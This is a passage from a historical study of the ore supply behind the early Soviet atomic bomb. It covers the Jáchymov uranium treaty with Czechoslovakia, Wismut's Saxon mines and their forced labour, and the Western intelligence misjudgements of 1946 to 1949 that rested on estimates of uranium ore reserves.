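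The full cabinet saw the treaty on 23 November and approved it unanimously. Fierlinger told the ministers that it would bring in money and did not need parliament's consent. Hubert Ripka, the minister of foreign trade, signed it that evening, three hours after the cabinet's approval, but with a different protocol attached. The ministers had agreed that Czechoslovak security forces would protect the mines and their secrets. The signed version left the rules to the joint commission and added that the whole agreement was strictly confidential.

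### Terms and price

The treaty committed Czechoslovakia to do everything it could to increase mining at Jáchymov, and it covered every other deposit in the country, including any not yet discovered. It did not mention uranium by name. Each government appointed two members to the commission, which planned output and set prices by unanimous agreement. The Soviet Union was to supply equipment and experts, and it chose the technical director, the chief engineer and the head of technical control.

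Zeman suggests that the Belgian agreement of 1944 may have served as a model for the treaty, since Stalin and Beria were well informed about the Manhattan Project. Both were secret, long-term deals that reserved a small country's ore for great powers and let the seller keep a little for research. But the Belgians had sold a fixed quantity and given first refusal on the rest, and their own company ran the mine. Czechoslovakia sold nearly everything in advance to the Soviet Union, which also helped run the mine and already had soldiers there.

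The Soviet Union paid Czechoslovakia the cost of producing the ore plus a "normal percentage" of profit. The two sides soon disagreed about which costs counted, and Soviet officials tried to leave out miners' housing. The profit margin was 18% until a 1949 protocol cut it to 15%, and another protocol cut it to 10% in 1952. Under these terms, Czechoslovakia couldn't lose money on costs the Soviet Union accepted, but it also couldn't charge more because uranium was scarce.

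Czechoslovakia's loss is hard to determine. Hakl repeats an estimate that up to 1951 the country received about 11 billion crowns less than it would have at the price the United States paid for Congolese uranium. He gives that price as 15,000 to 18,000 crowns a kilogram, or at least $300 at the official rate of 50 crowns to the dollar. At that price, the Trust's first Belgian contract alone would have cost about $400 million, but the Trust had only $25 million to spend in April 1945. The Congolese price he gives must be far too high, and so must the estimated loss.

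The border did not move either. Moscow supported none of the Czechoslovak territorial claims.

### Masaryk's speech

Jan Masaryk, the foreign minister, led the Czechoslovak delegation to the first session of the United Nations General Assembly in London. On 17 January 1946 he told the Assembly he hoped that no Czechoslovak uranium would ever be used for mass destruction, and that his country wanted to dedicate its mines to peaceful uses. The delegates applauded, and according to Masaryk the Soviet ones did so ostentatiously. Reuters then reported that he favoured international inspection of uranium mines. Hakl writes that Masaryk had said so in reply to a question, but Masaryk maintained that the reporter had built the story on a chance remark.

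The speech caused alarm in Prague. Fierlinger cabled that the government must not be drawn into such discussions because of its obligations to the Soviet Union, "which have to remain secret". The deputy prime ministers, both communist and non-communist, disowned the speech and sent an official to tell the Soviet ambassador that it did not represent government policy. Masaryk offered to resign.

The passage had come from Jan Bělehrádek, a professor on the delegation who, unlike Masaryk, knew nothing of the treaty. The historian Karel Kaplan thinks Masaryk believed he was acting within the agreement as the cabinet had approved it, and didn't know that the signed protocol was different. That is possible, but in his reply to Prague Masaryk wrote that the treaty "of course has to remain secret". He more likely thought he could express a hope about uranium without revealing who was buying it. Zeman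 considers the episode a missed chance for Czechoslovakia to take a stand on international control of uranium, but by then the government had promised nearly all its ore to the Soviet Union.

### Output and miners

Hakl's figures, taken from Czech research, show that the industry grew quickly from almost nothing. The table gives uranium in tonnes and includes Zeman's count of prisoners of war for 1948.

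| Year | From mines | From dumps and stocks | Employees | German prisoners of war | Convicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 237 | – | – |
| 1946 | 14.5 | 3.5 | 909 | 847 | – |
| 1947 | 44.7 | 15.4 | 3,742 | 1,956 | – |
| 1948 | 84.2 | 18.6 | 7,966 | 3,563 | – |
| 1949 | 92.9 | not given | 13,653 | 3,390 | 1,135 |

Jáchymov ore averaged about 0.14% uranium in 1946, twice the grade of Central Asian ore. At that grade, the 14.5 tonnes of uranium that came from the Jáchymov mines that year would have required digging about 10,000 tonnes of rock. Combine No. 6 in Central Asia dug 18,000 tonnes, which contained slightly less uranium in total. It had about ten times as many people, though many of them were still doing construction work.

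In October 1947 the Soviet Union asked Czechoslovakia to triple output in 1948, which would have required investment of 1.156 billion crowns instead of the planned 160 million. Soviet lenders were to cover the difference. Output rose by about 70% that year. The Soviet Union had sent 107 experts to Jáchymov at the start of 1947, but they brought their own working methods, and the enterprise ended up with two rival management systems.

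Ichikawa takes very different, Soviet-derived figures from the memoirs of Angelina Guskova, a doctor in the Soviet nuclear industry. She writes that Czechoslovakia had delivered 102 tonnes by 1949, 84.1 of them in that year alone. These are almost exactly the Czech figures for 1948, when mines and dumps together produced 102.7 tonnes and the mines alone 84.2. She seems to have dated them a year late and mistaken the annual total for a cumulative one. Her figure of 140,000 miners in 1949 is ten times the Czech count, probably because of an extra zero. For 1953 she gives 56,800 workers, while the Czech records give 40,317. The most ambitious Czechoslovak plan for 1949 to 1953 called for nearly 57,000, so her number may be a target that the mines never reached.

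The Czech figures have errors too. One of Hakl's tables gives 281.3 tonnes for both 1949 and 1950. The 1949 figure must be a copying mistake, since the plan for that year was only 126 tonnes. The 147 tonnes given in the veterans' history of Wismut is more plausible. Brumme (2025), in *Uranium Mining in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Romania, Hungary and Poland 1945–1990*, attributes such contradictions across the Soviet bloc to the secrecy of the time.

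Labour was short because Czechoslovakia was expelling its Germans, who had made up nearly a quarter of the prewar population. The Soviet Union offered to send some 53,000 of its own citizens. Prague refused, fearing a new national minority, and accepted German prisoners of war instead. It later moved up to 5,000 of the remaining German civilians from the interior to the Jáchymov district, although it had been trying to clear the borderlands of Germans. *Těžba uranu versus „očista” pohraničí*, a study of the region's postwar migrations, describes uranium mining as a top state priority.

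The communists took full power in February 1948, and in January 1949 the joint commission and the justice ministry began to discuss using convicts as miners. They set a target of 5,000 for that year, then raised it to 5,500, and the commission later asked for 6,400. The first 209 arrived in March. The deputy justice minister objected that the courts could not convict so many people by the end of the year. To supply the mines, his superior, Alexej Čepička, ordered judges to clear their pending cases by 30 June and had prisoners sent there before their sentences were final.

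Survivors told RFE/RL that they had worked in radioactive dust without masks or ventilation. Guards marched them to the shafts packed together and bound by a steel rope, a formation the prisoners called a "Russian bus". In January 1950, 41.6% of the 3,980 prisoners at Jáchymov were political prisoners. Czech records show that prisoners made up only about a third of the workforce even at the peak in 1953, although RFE/RL reports that they soon outnumbered paid miners. René's total of 65,000 prisoners is compatible with the Czech records because it covers everyone who passed through the camps up to 1961.

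The Czechoslovak convicts arrived too late to supply the first bomb, and the uranium they dug went mostly into later weapons. Before Reactor A started up in June 1948, German prisoners of war had made up about half the workforce or more.

### What the West knew

In September 1945, more than two months before Ripka signed the treaty, the British Foreign Office feared that Czechoslovakia would make a uranium agreement with Moscow. On 4 January 1946 the British consul in Karlovy Vary visited Jáchymov and reported that the mines were in Russian hands, with a garrison of about forty men. The next day the Czechoslovak news agency announced that the Red Army had left and that mining had resumed to produce radium for medicine. In February a French diplomat told a British friend that Stalin had asked Fierlinger for the mine's whole output. By then even the postmaster at Jáchymov had heard of some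 kind of treaty.

In March the British asked Sir Charles Hambro to find out more. He had run Britain's wartime sabotage service and supervised the removal of uranium from Germany, and he was going to Prague on business for his family's bank. Hambro asked the Czech authorities whether he could export uranium from Jáchymov. They told him the railways were too overloaded to carry the ore, that they would process it locally for radium, and that the Russians were interested but nobody was exporting any. Hambro thought the radium plan was an excuse.

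By 3 February 1947, American naval intelligence knew of the treaty, the security measures and the mining methods at Jáchymov. Further reports over the next months showed that the mines were growing fast and sending all their uranium east. The West had suspected an agreement before one existed, and confirmed the treaty about fourteen months after it was signed.

### Whether the West could have stopped it

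Knowing sooner would have helped little. By the time the Foreign Office voiced its fears, Soviet soldiers controlled the mine and Czechoslovakia relied for its security on its 1943 alliance with Moscow. A better price could not have outweighed that. An earlier contract between the Trust and Beneš's government, which like the Belgian one had spent most of the war in London, would have been of about as little use as the Dutch promise over the Indies. No hostile army could reach the Congo, but Jáchymov was under German occupation and then in the path of the Red Army.

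Only troops could have kept the mine from the Soviet Union. In May 1945 the Americans had stopped near Karlovy Vary, less than 20 kilometres away. A later book by Zeman and the German historian Rainer Karlsch implies that Washington and London might have negotiated a different line between the armies if they had known how much uranium the mountains held. *Na uranu záleží. Středoevropský uran v mezinárodní politice 1900–1960* (Bílý 2021), a review of the Czech edition, finds that the book neither argues this systematically nor supports it with enough evidence. These doubts are justified. The Americans had crossed an agreed boundary to seize the barrels at Stassfurt, but that took a few days. To deny the Soviet Union a mine, they would have had to hold the district for years against an ally's claims, for a deposit that then seemed small.

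Losing the Czechoslovak ore would have delayed the first Soviet bomb little, if at all. The other mines working for the Soviet project would still have produced ore containing about 396 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1947, enough for about 220 tonnes of metal at 56% recovery. With the 195 tonnes captured in Germany, Soviet engineers would have had about twice what F-1 and Reactor A required. The loss would have made the later arsenal smaller, because Czechoslovakia supplied about 14% of the uranium mined for the Soviet project up to 1950.

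## Saxony and the Wismut mines

The mountains around Jáchymov continue north across the border into Saxony, where Germans call them the Erzgebirge, or Ore Mountains. From 1946 to 1950 mines in East Germany, nearly all of them on the Saxon side of these mountains, supplied the Soviet project with about four times as much uranium as Czechoslovakia did, and more than twice as much as the Soviet Union's own mines. Groves drew up two lists of uranium sources in 1945, and neither included Germany. Miners had dug silver at Schneeberg since the fifteenth century, and by 1945 they were working its veins for bismuth. They treated any uranium they found as a by-product.

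### The search of 1945

In August 1945 Colonel Alexandrov, the NKVD geologist inspecting Jáchymov, also led a small team into Saxony. American troops had pulled back behind the agreed zone boundary that summer. The team read the archives of the mining academy at Freiberg, measured radioactivity in old waste heaps and galleries, and estimated that the Ore Mountains held 150 tonnes of uranium. Even with no losses in processing, that would barely have been enough for a first plutonium bomb.

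Professor Schumacher, a German expert at the Freiberg academy, thought there was very little hope of finding much uranium at Schneeberg, because pitchblende, the richest uranium mineral, occurred only here and there in individual veins. He advised the Soviet team not to bother measuring radioactivity there. His colleague Professor Elsner wrote that Schneeberg's uranium could never support a mine and interested only mineralogists.

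Both men judged the veins as a mining company would. The veins of the Ore Mountains are cracks that hot water once filled with minerals. A vein can be barren for a long stretch and then hold a pocket of ore with several per cent uranium, in places as much as 40%, so a sample from the wall of a gallery gives little idea of what lies a few metres further in. A company that has to justify its spending in advance cannot count ore it cannot measure, so it treats that ore as absent.

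The Soviet government began cautiously. On 14 September 1945 the Special Committee, which supervised the bomb project under Beria, approved a party of five specialists for two months. Wismut's company timeline dates the Saxon search unit from that day, but according to the НП «Висмутяне» history, Zavenyagin had ordered its creation on 13 August.

The party worked at Schneeberg and Johanngeorgenstadt from 26 September to 27 November. It surveyed 8.6 kilometres of old underground galleries with bad air and unsafe roofs, using a portable gamma counter that no one had used for prospecting before. Its geologists found only about 20 tonnes of uranium ready to mine, 15 of them at Johanngeorgenstadt. They planned to add at least ten tonnes to the reserves in 1946.

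### Reserves that grew with the digging

In April 1946 the Soviet government told the exploration party to keep exploring and to mine at least one tonne of uranium as a trial. Saxony delivered 15.7 tonnes that year. Wismut's timeline gives 17.2 tonnes for 1946, and the difference may be ore that miners had dug but not yet shipped. One reopened shaft at Johanngeorgenstadt, the Frisch Glück, produced 6.4 tonnes.

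Exploring and mining were largely the same work. Miners drove a gallery along a vein while operators with radiation counters tested the rock. They sent any ore to the surface, and the new gallery gave them access to the veins that crossed it. In August and September 1946 they found seven thick, rich veins under Oberschlema, a spa town known for its radioactive water. By the end of 1947 they knew of 57. They also explored the neighbouring ground and found Niederschlema-Alberoda, which is the largest uranium deposit of its type in the world according to the НП «Висмутяне» history.

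The official estimates rose as the galleries grew longer.

| Date | Uranium, tonnes | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1945 | 150 | Ore Mountains |
| Winter 1945–46 | 20, ready to mine | Johanngeorgenstadt and Schneeberg |
| 1946 | 300 | Parts of the same two deposits |
| Summer 1946 | 1,500 | Four deposits |
| February 1947 | 1,200 | Oberschlema, Johanngeorgenstadt, Schneeberg, the Annaberg mines and old waste heaps |

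The geologists' estimates covered different areas and used different standards of proof, and the drop in February 1947 shows how rough they were. Still, all of them were too low. By the end of 1950 Wismut had delivered 2,479 tonnes, more than sixteen times the 1945 estimate and twice the February 1947 one.

Saxony's uranium reserves grew because digging revealed more ore and because a government that would pay almost anything for uranium judged far more of the ore worth mining. Neither change required the Ore Mountains to be unusual, so much the same could have happened in any old mining district where nobody had looked hard for uranium.

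Digging did not always succeed, however. Around Marienberg, Wismut worked 27 shafts between 1947 and 1954 and got 121 tonnes of uranium, less than five tonnes a shaft. At Schneeberg, further exploration failed to confirm the reserves the geologists had hoped for, and miners exhausted the deposit by 1958. Schumacher and Elsner were therefore nearly right about Schneeberg itself, but the great deposits lay next to it. The Soviet geologists found them because they had the resources to sink shafts in many places that turned out to hold little ore.

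By the end of 1990, the company had produced 216,350 tonnes of uranium, according to Wismut's *State within the GDR state*. That is more than 1,400 times Alexandrov's estimate, though the comparison is a little unfair because his estimate was for the Ore Mountains. Much of the later uranium came from Thuringia, to the west, where Soviet geologists began intensive exploration only in 1949. In 1967, its best year, Wismut produced 7,110 tonnes from the two regions combined.

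*The Wismut Remediation Project* (Lersow and Schmidt, 2006) and the НП «Висмутяне» history both give a higher total of 231,000 tonnes. The most likely reason is that the higher figure is the uranium in the ore and the lower one is the uranium recovered from it. The gap is about 6%, a plausible loss for modern mills. But according to the НП «Висмутяне» history, all 231,000 tonnes were delivered to the Soviet Union, which does not fit this explanation, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

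### From search party to company

In August 1946 the Saxon operation had only 242 people, 60 of them Soviet specialists. In October the Soviet government assigned it a brigade of 2,596 soldiers, 150 lorries with drivers, and a team of tunnellers from the Moscow metro. The government put Mikhail Maltsev, a major general of the secret police, in charge. He had run the coal mines at Vorkuta, a labour-camp complex in the Arctic.

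On 30 May 1947 the Soviet military administration in Saxony transferred six mining administrations and an ore mill from German to Soviet ownership as war reparations. By the end of that year, the Soviet authorities had expropriated every mining administration that might be useful for uranium, according to Loewe-Hannatzsch's *Umweltpolitik im Uranerzbergbau der SAG/SDAG Wismut in der DDR* (2020).

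Maltsev and his deputy registered the new owner in the town of Aue as a branch of a Soviet joint-stock company for non-ferrous metals. They called it Wismut, the German word for bismuth. The НП «Висмутяне» history dates the registration to 2 June 1947, but Wismut's timeline gives 2 July, the day the court confirmed that the company had paid its fee.

The Soviet Union financed Wismut with the profits of other German firms it had taken as reparations, and German miners did most of the digging. The East German government received no figures on reserves or output until April 1955.

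### Output and its share of Soviet supply

The best annual series is in the НП «Висмутяне» history, which draws on published Soviet documents. The table compares that series with the uranium in all the ore that the Soviet Union and its satellites mined for the project.

| Year | Wismut, tonnes of uranium | Share of the year's total | Share of all mined since 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 15.7 | 14% | 13% |
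| 1947 | 150.0 | 44% | 36% |
| 1948 | 321.2 | 51% | 44% |
| 1949 | 767.8 | 61% | 53% |
| 1950 | 1,224.2 | 60% | 56% |

If output was steady through 1949, Wismut had supplied about half of all the uranium mined for the project by the August test. But the uranium for the first bomb had to be in Reactor A by mid-1948, and by the end of 1947 Wismut's share was only 36%.

The first Soviet bomb did not depend on Saxon uranium, though some probably went into the reactor. According to Wismut's timeline, the bomb used uranium from the Ore Mountains. Without Saxony, the other mines would still have produced ore containing about 297 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1947. With the oxide captured in Germany, that would have been ample for both of the first reactors.

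Saxony mattered much more for the bombs that followed. At 56% recovery, Wismut's deliveries up to 1950 would have provided about 1,390 tonnes of metal, enough for about 23 plutonium bombs at 60 tonnes each. Loewe-Hannatzsch argues that access to Jáchymov was important but that only the occupation of East Germany gave the Soviet project a lasting advantage, and the output figures support her. But the Americans had collected far more uranium by January 1947 than all the mines working for the Soviet project had produced by the end of 1950, so her further claim that Moscow closed its "uranium gap" with the United States within a very short time is too strong for these years.

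### Rich lumps and poor rock

Saxon ore varied so much that an average grade would be misleading. Miners picked out the richest pieces by hand at the rock face, packed them in metal boxes, and received a bonus for each box. A sorting plant then separated lumps with more than 3% uranium from ore with 1 to 3%. One tonne of 3% ore contained as much uranium as 43 tonnes of the rock Combine No. 6 was digging in Central Asia. Early in 1949, informants brought American intelligence two lumps from Johanngeorgenstadt that contained 22% and 11% uranium oxide.

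The rest of the ore was very poor. *Information on Uranium Mining in East Germany* (1950) is the CIA's translation of statements that several former Wismut workers made in February 1950 about their jobs. One of them, a shift foreman at a mill in Aue, put the average uranium content of the ore it received at 0.01 to 0.018%, or 10 to 18 kilograms per hundred tonnes. The mill ground the ore, dissolved the uranium in hydrochloric acid or soda, and produced a concentrate that was still less than 3% uranium.

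The best ore went by rail to Brest, on the Soviet border, without passing through a German mill. Another worker reported that three or four trains of about 40 wagons left Oberschlema for Brest in October 1949, with 15 or 20 tonnes of ore in each wagon. At a grade of 3%, that ore would have contained between 54 and 96 tonnes of uranium. Wismut's output that year averaged 64 tonnes a month. The grade is an assumption, and Oberschlema was only one of Wismut's loading points, but the worker's count suggests that the Soviet output figures are about the right size.

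### Old shafts and new miners

Saxony had advantages that Central Asia lacked. Its old mines already had shafts and galleries, and each was near a road and a railway. High-voltage lines crossed the district, and some local men were experienced miners. In the late summer of 1946, soldiers and German workers began to restore 13 old mines and build 11 new ones. At Oberschlema they sank more than 20 shafts within nine square kilometres in three years.

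The old workings were too narrow for such intensive mining, and many had only natural ventilation. Miners climbed in and out by ladder, dug with picks, crowbars and shovels, and pushed the rock out by hand. Where there were no wagons, they carried the ore in rucksacks. Many of the officers who ran the shafts knew nothing about mining.

In 1946 no one in Moscow knew how long the occupation would last, so Wismut's predecessor had to extract the uranium as fast as possible without large capital investment, according to the НП «Висмутяне» history. It used men for work that a company expecting to stay for decades would have done with hoists and compressors.

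The workforce at Oberschlema grew from 2,300 in November 1946 to about 7,000 three months later. In 1950, Wismut as a whole employed 195,900 people and delivered 1,224 tonnes of uranium. That was about six kilograms per worker, or some 20 grams a day over 300 working days.

Many of the first miners were conscripted. In January 1946 the Allied Control Council, which governed occupied Germany, imposed compulsory labour on people who had been out of work for six months or more, and the labour exchanges used this power to staff the mines. In April the Aue exchange was ordered to provide 800 men. About 70% of the German workers were resettlers, many of whom had come from Poland and Czechoslovakia with nothing. Czechoslovakia was expelling its Germans while it ran short of miners at Jáchymov, on the other side of the mountains from the Saxon mines.

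The НП «Висмутяне» history plays down the coercion. It says that Wismut never used convicts and that only 1% of the 72,342 workers recruited through the labour exchanges in 1949 were compelled. The veterans who compiled it wrote partly to refute the idea that Wismut was a Gulag for miners. The 1% figure also leaves out the first three years, when compulsion was at its worst. Even in 1949 the exchanges had quotas to fill. A former Wismut recruiter told interviewers that the towns of Kamenz and Bautzen each had to provide 300 men every three months.

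The system changed, however, because conscripts were poor miners. Some signed on, collected their ration cards and disappeared within days. From November 1947 Wismut paid its underground workers 40% more than other ore mines in the Soviet zone did. It gave them up to four "Stalin parcels" of meat, butter, sugar and other food for exceeding their targets. They also received two litres of spirits a month, which they nicknamed *Kumpeltod*, or "miner's death". The Soviet authorities also offered immediate release to German prisoners of war with useful skills who agreed to work there. By 1949, according to one of the workers' statements, a miner could earn from 500 to more than 1,000 marks a month, while the dispatchers working beside him earned 200 to 300.

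Conditions outside the mines were also hard. The mining area was a closed zone under military guard, and outsiders needed a pass to enter. It had little farmland, and in March 1947 women in Aue, Johanngeorgenstadt and Zschorlau marched to demand more potatoes. The next month the chairman of the Saxon trade unions gave a visiting Soviet delegation a letter about the mines. He asked for work clothes, boots and leave for miners to visit their families, and he asked that punishment be limited to fines. The letter reached Molotov, and in May the Soviet commander in Germany ordered improvements.

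### Accidents, dust and radon

Most of the new workers had never been underground. According to the НП «Висмутяне» history, their inexperience caused a great many accidents, and one foreman often had to supervise 200 miners or more. The company at first responded with a 12-hour safety course. A dispatcher who worked at a shaft in Annaberg in 1949 called the safety conditions very bad.

Neither side of the dispute has a reliable count of the dead from those years. When a fire broke out underground at Johanngeorgenstadt in November 1949, West Berlin newspapers reported first 400 deaths, then more than 2,300, then 3,700. In the НП «Висмутяне» veterans' history, a short circuit in a hoist caused the fire and one person died, a pump attendant who stayed at his post waiting for his relief. One of the newspapers later reported that 1,281 miners had died in accidents in six months, citing what it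 said was an internal Wismut document. Western papers had already exaggerated about Wismut, and the veterans had a company to defend, so neither is a good source for a total.

Disease took much longer to appear. Until the middle of 1947 many miners drilled without water, which filled the narrow galleries with quartz dust. The dust causes silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Uranium ore also gives off radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer and builds up where ventilation is poor. Thousands of Wismut miners eventually developed silicosis or lung cancer. Doctors had described lung cancer among the Schneeberg miners in 1879, yet Loewe-Hannatzsch finds that concern about radiation played no part in the company's early years.

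*The wild years*, from Wismut's present-day successor, a German state company, describes that period's poor working conditions and complete disregard for the environment of a densely populated region.

### The cost that Moscow did not pay

The Soviet government mined uranium in Saxony with a disregard for cost that Groves had not expected. Wages made up about 60% of the cost of the uranium, and no private firm could have employed nearly 200,000 people to dig six kilograms each. But the Soviet government paid little of this cost itself, because the military occupation gave it the land, the mines, the workers and the money to pay them.

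Much of this labour was wasted, as cuts made after the emergency showed. In 1951 Wismut closed its least promising mines and reduced its workforce by 42,800, and its unit costs fell by 23%. A company concerned with profit would never have opened many of those shafts, but it would also have been less likely to find the veins at Oberschlema and Niederschlema, because nobody could know in advance which shafts would succeed.

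Germany is still paying for the damage. Lersow and Schmidt list 48 waste heaps containing about 311 million cubic metres of rock, or about 1,400 cubic metres for each tonne of uranium that Wismut produced. The Soviet Union gave up its shares in 1991 and left the clean-up to the German government. By 2014 the government had spent about 6 billion euros on it, or about 28 euros per kilogram of uranium produced.

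## How ore figures misled the estimates of 1946 to 1949

In July 1949 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to exhaust Saxony's uranium within about a year, but the mining company Wismut went on extracting it for another four decades. Analysts had been making similar mistakes about ore since 1947, which helps explain why the Soviet test of 29 August 1949 came much earlier than they had forecast.

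The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) forecast when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, combining other agencies' intelligence into a single national judgment. Many of its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project's Foreign Intelligence Section. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their predictions.

### The forecasts

ORE made its first forecast in October 1946, in one paragraph of a report on Soviet weapons in general. It warned that estimates reaching ten years ahead were "at best educated guesswork".

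| Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" |
| 15 December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably |
| 23 July 1948 (British) | By January 1951 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 most probably |

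In 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) treated every year from 1950 to 1953 as equally likely for the first Soviet bomb. As the analysts learned more, they settled on 1953, the year in that range furthest from the actual date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates.

Other agencies shared ORE's error. The intelligence agencies of the State Department, the Army and the Air Force, along with the Atomic Energy Commission, had all agreed to the July 1948 forecast that President Truman received in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948).

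The British forecast came from the Joint Intelligence Committee in London. According to Steury, the committee based its date mainly on the limited supply of "weapons-grade uranium". That term normally means highly enriched uranium, but he seems to mean uranium from good ore. The British therefore also assumed that ore was scarce, but their date was two and a half years earlier than the Americans' most probable date of 1953, so that assumption alone did not lead to the later date.

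### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer in Berlin told the Americans that the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts who followed up the report, tells the story in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. He and his colleagues knew that the Auer company had used calcium to make uranium metal for the wartime German project, and that Auer's Nikolaus Riehl and his research team were now working for the Soviet Union.

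By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the report. The Soviet authorities wanted 30 tons of calcium a month, so pure that the works would have to distil it.

Calcium turns a uranium compound into metal by taking away the other element. With uranium fluoride, the reaction is

UF₄ + 2Ca → U + 2CaF₂

Producing one uranium atom, which weighs 238 units, takes two calcium atoms, which together weigh about 80, so a ton of calcium can yield at most about three tons of uranium. Because some calcium always goes to waste, Lowenhaupt allows two tons of uranium for each ton of calcium in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*. At that ratio, 30 tons of calcium a month would make 60 tons of uranium metal, and three months' output would have supplied a first plutonium bomb.

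The analysts looked hard for an innocent explanation. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of 95% pure calcium for radio valves, along with some 20 tons of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The German navy and air force had bought calcium hydride for inflating balloons. None of these uses called for distilled metal. American firms made only three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic purposes. (Steury mistakes this for total American production, but Union Carbide was selling most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission.)

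The Soviet specifications for distilled calcium were even more telling, because they set strict limits on boron and other elements that absorb neutrons, which would not matter to a maker of bearings. Frank Spedding, a uranium metallurgist at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, tested samples and by late 1947 had found the calcium adequate by American reactor standards.

An agent with access to the firm's records then reported that three rail cars of calcium had left Bitterfeld on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, the town near Moscow where Riehl's group worked. The British had already learned that a ten-ton car of ore left the Jáchymov district for Elektrostal every ten days. Because both ore and calcium were arriving by the carload, Elektrostal had to be the site of a full-scale uranium metal plant.

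However, the works produced less than the 30 tons a month that the Soviets had ordered. Steury writes that Bitterfeld was already shipping that much in January 1947, but Lowenhaupt gives it as the Soviet requirement. According to a British count, the works had made only 112 tons of distilled calcium by the end of 1947, partly because they lacked vacuum pumps. That was still enough to produce about 225 tons of uranium, more than F-1 and Reactor A needed together.

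### The report of June 1947

The analysts who had collected this evidence summed it up on 1 June 1947. They had recently moved from the Manhattan Project to the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner. They took the calcium order to mean that the Soviet Union was building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, about as much as two Hanford reactors.

They then compared this programme with their figures for ore. They credited the Soviet Union with 514 tons of uranium oxide already available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. The oxide contained about 437 tons of metal, so at the rate the calcium implied the supply would last

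(437 + 2,200) ÷ (60 × 12) ≈ 3.7 years

with nothing lost in processing. The analysts concluded that the reserves could not support a project of this size. They decided that the programme was going badly and had made only enough metal for "a very small pilot reactor".

The analysts' figures for the ore reserves and the factory could not both be right, and they trusted the one for the reserves. The evidence for the factory was much better. It came from several engineers, and later also from shipping papers and laboratory tests, while the reserve figure depended on prewar surveys of a country that had hardly looked for uranium. The calcium order also showed what the Soviet government expected, and that government knew more about its mines than any geologist in Washington did.

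The reserve figure would not have ruled out an early bomb even if it had been right. The available oxide contained 437 tons of metal, which was roughly what the Soviet project had actually captured and mined by then, and two to three times what a first plutonium bomb required. The figure might have limited the size of the Soviet arsenal, but the analysts used it as a reason to doubt that production had begun.

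Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris". No one, he wrote, had considered that the Russians might be planning with full engineering information and that the American figures for their uranium might be too low. This gives Soviet planners a little too much credit, because they were building for uranium that nobody had found yet. They ordered the calcium in April 1946, and early in 1947 their own geologists counted only about 1,400 tonnes of uranium in the Soviet Union and 1,200 in Saxony, not far from the American total. By 1949 Moscow's miners had found the uranium. At 56% recovery, the ore they dug that year was enough for about 59 tonnes of metal a month, almost exactly the rate the calcium order had implied.

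The American reserve figure was a fair summary of what anyone knew in 1947, but the analysts mistakenly treated it as an upper limit on what the Soviet Union could mine.

British and American officers were sure enough of where the calcium was going to risk an agent's life, while the official estimates still gave more weight to the ore. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who ran British atomic intelligence, and Charles Campbell, one of Lowenhaupt's colleagues, devised a plan to ruin Soviet reactor fuel by contaminating the calcium made at Bitterfeld. A British agent would add a little boron, enriched in the isotope that absorbs neutrons so that routine analysis would be unlikely to reveal it. The Americans supplied the boron, but the works stopped distilling calcium for a year, and the agent, afraid of discovery, refused to add as much as the plan required. The boron went back into storage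 after the Soviet test.

### More ore, but the same probable date

In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that its earlier estimates of Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. It had consulted geologists again, read more of the literature and received some information from the field. It therefore raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union might have in 1955, to at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950. It still considered 1953 the most probable date for the first bomb. Six months later, according to Steury, the agency reported that it did not have enough information to reappraise its earlier estimates.

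The analysts reasonably used ore reserves to estimate how many bombs the Soviet Union could build, not when it would build the first. But they then needed another reason to expect five more years of Soviet work, and the memorandum to Truman did not give one. It said only that they had to project from American, British and Canadian experience, and that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

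An interagency committee produced the last full estimate before the first Soviet test, dated 1 July 1949. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department set out its uranium figures in a covering note. The table compares them with Soviet output for 1949, converted to oxide from the Wismut veterans' figures. The American range for the Soviet Union's own mines is the total minus the amount Arneson attributed to foreign mines.

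| Source of ore | American estimate, tons of oxide a year | Actual output in 1949, tonnes of oxide (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Saxony | 250–400 | 900 |
| Czechoslovakia | 200–250 | 170 |
| Soviet Union | 100–150 | 330 |
| Poland and Bulgaria | Small quantities | 90 |
| Total | 570–850 | 1,490 |

Saxony accounts for most of the shortfall. Arneson wrote that the Soviet Union was "hurriedly cleaning out" the Saxon deposits and should finish in about a year. He wrote that the Czechoslovak mines would last until between 1955 and 1957. He expected the Soviet project to have about 2,500 tons of uranium metal in all by 1957. It probably passed that total by the end of 1950, even at 56% recovery.

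The analysts estimated the ore already mined more accurately. They put the accumulated stock at 1,325 to 2,150 tons of oxide, most probably near the lower figure. The true amount was about 2,000 tonnes, not counting the oxide captured in 1945. As in 1947, they had a reasonable idea of how much uranium the Soviet Union had but badly underestimated how much more it would find.

The ore figures still conflicted with the calcium evidence. Lowenhaupt recalls that by mid-1949 the Soviet project had 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore figures allowed for 850 tons of metal, or 1,320 at most. The calcium suggested two reactors of 250 megawatts each, but the estimators cautiously assumed only one. That assumption was closer to the truth in the short term, because the first Soviet production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts. But it was too low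 for the next few years, when the Soviet Union built reactors with a total power of 700 to 800 megawatts.

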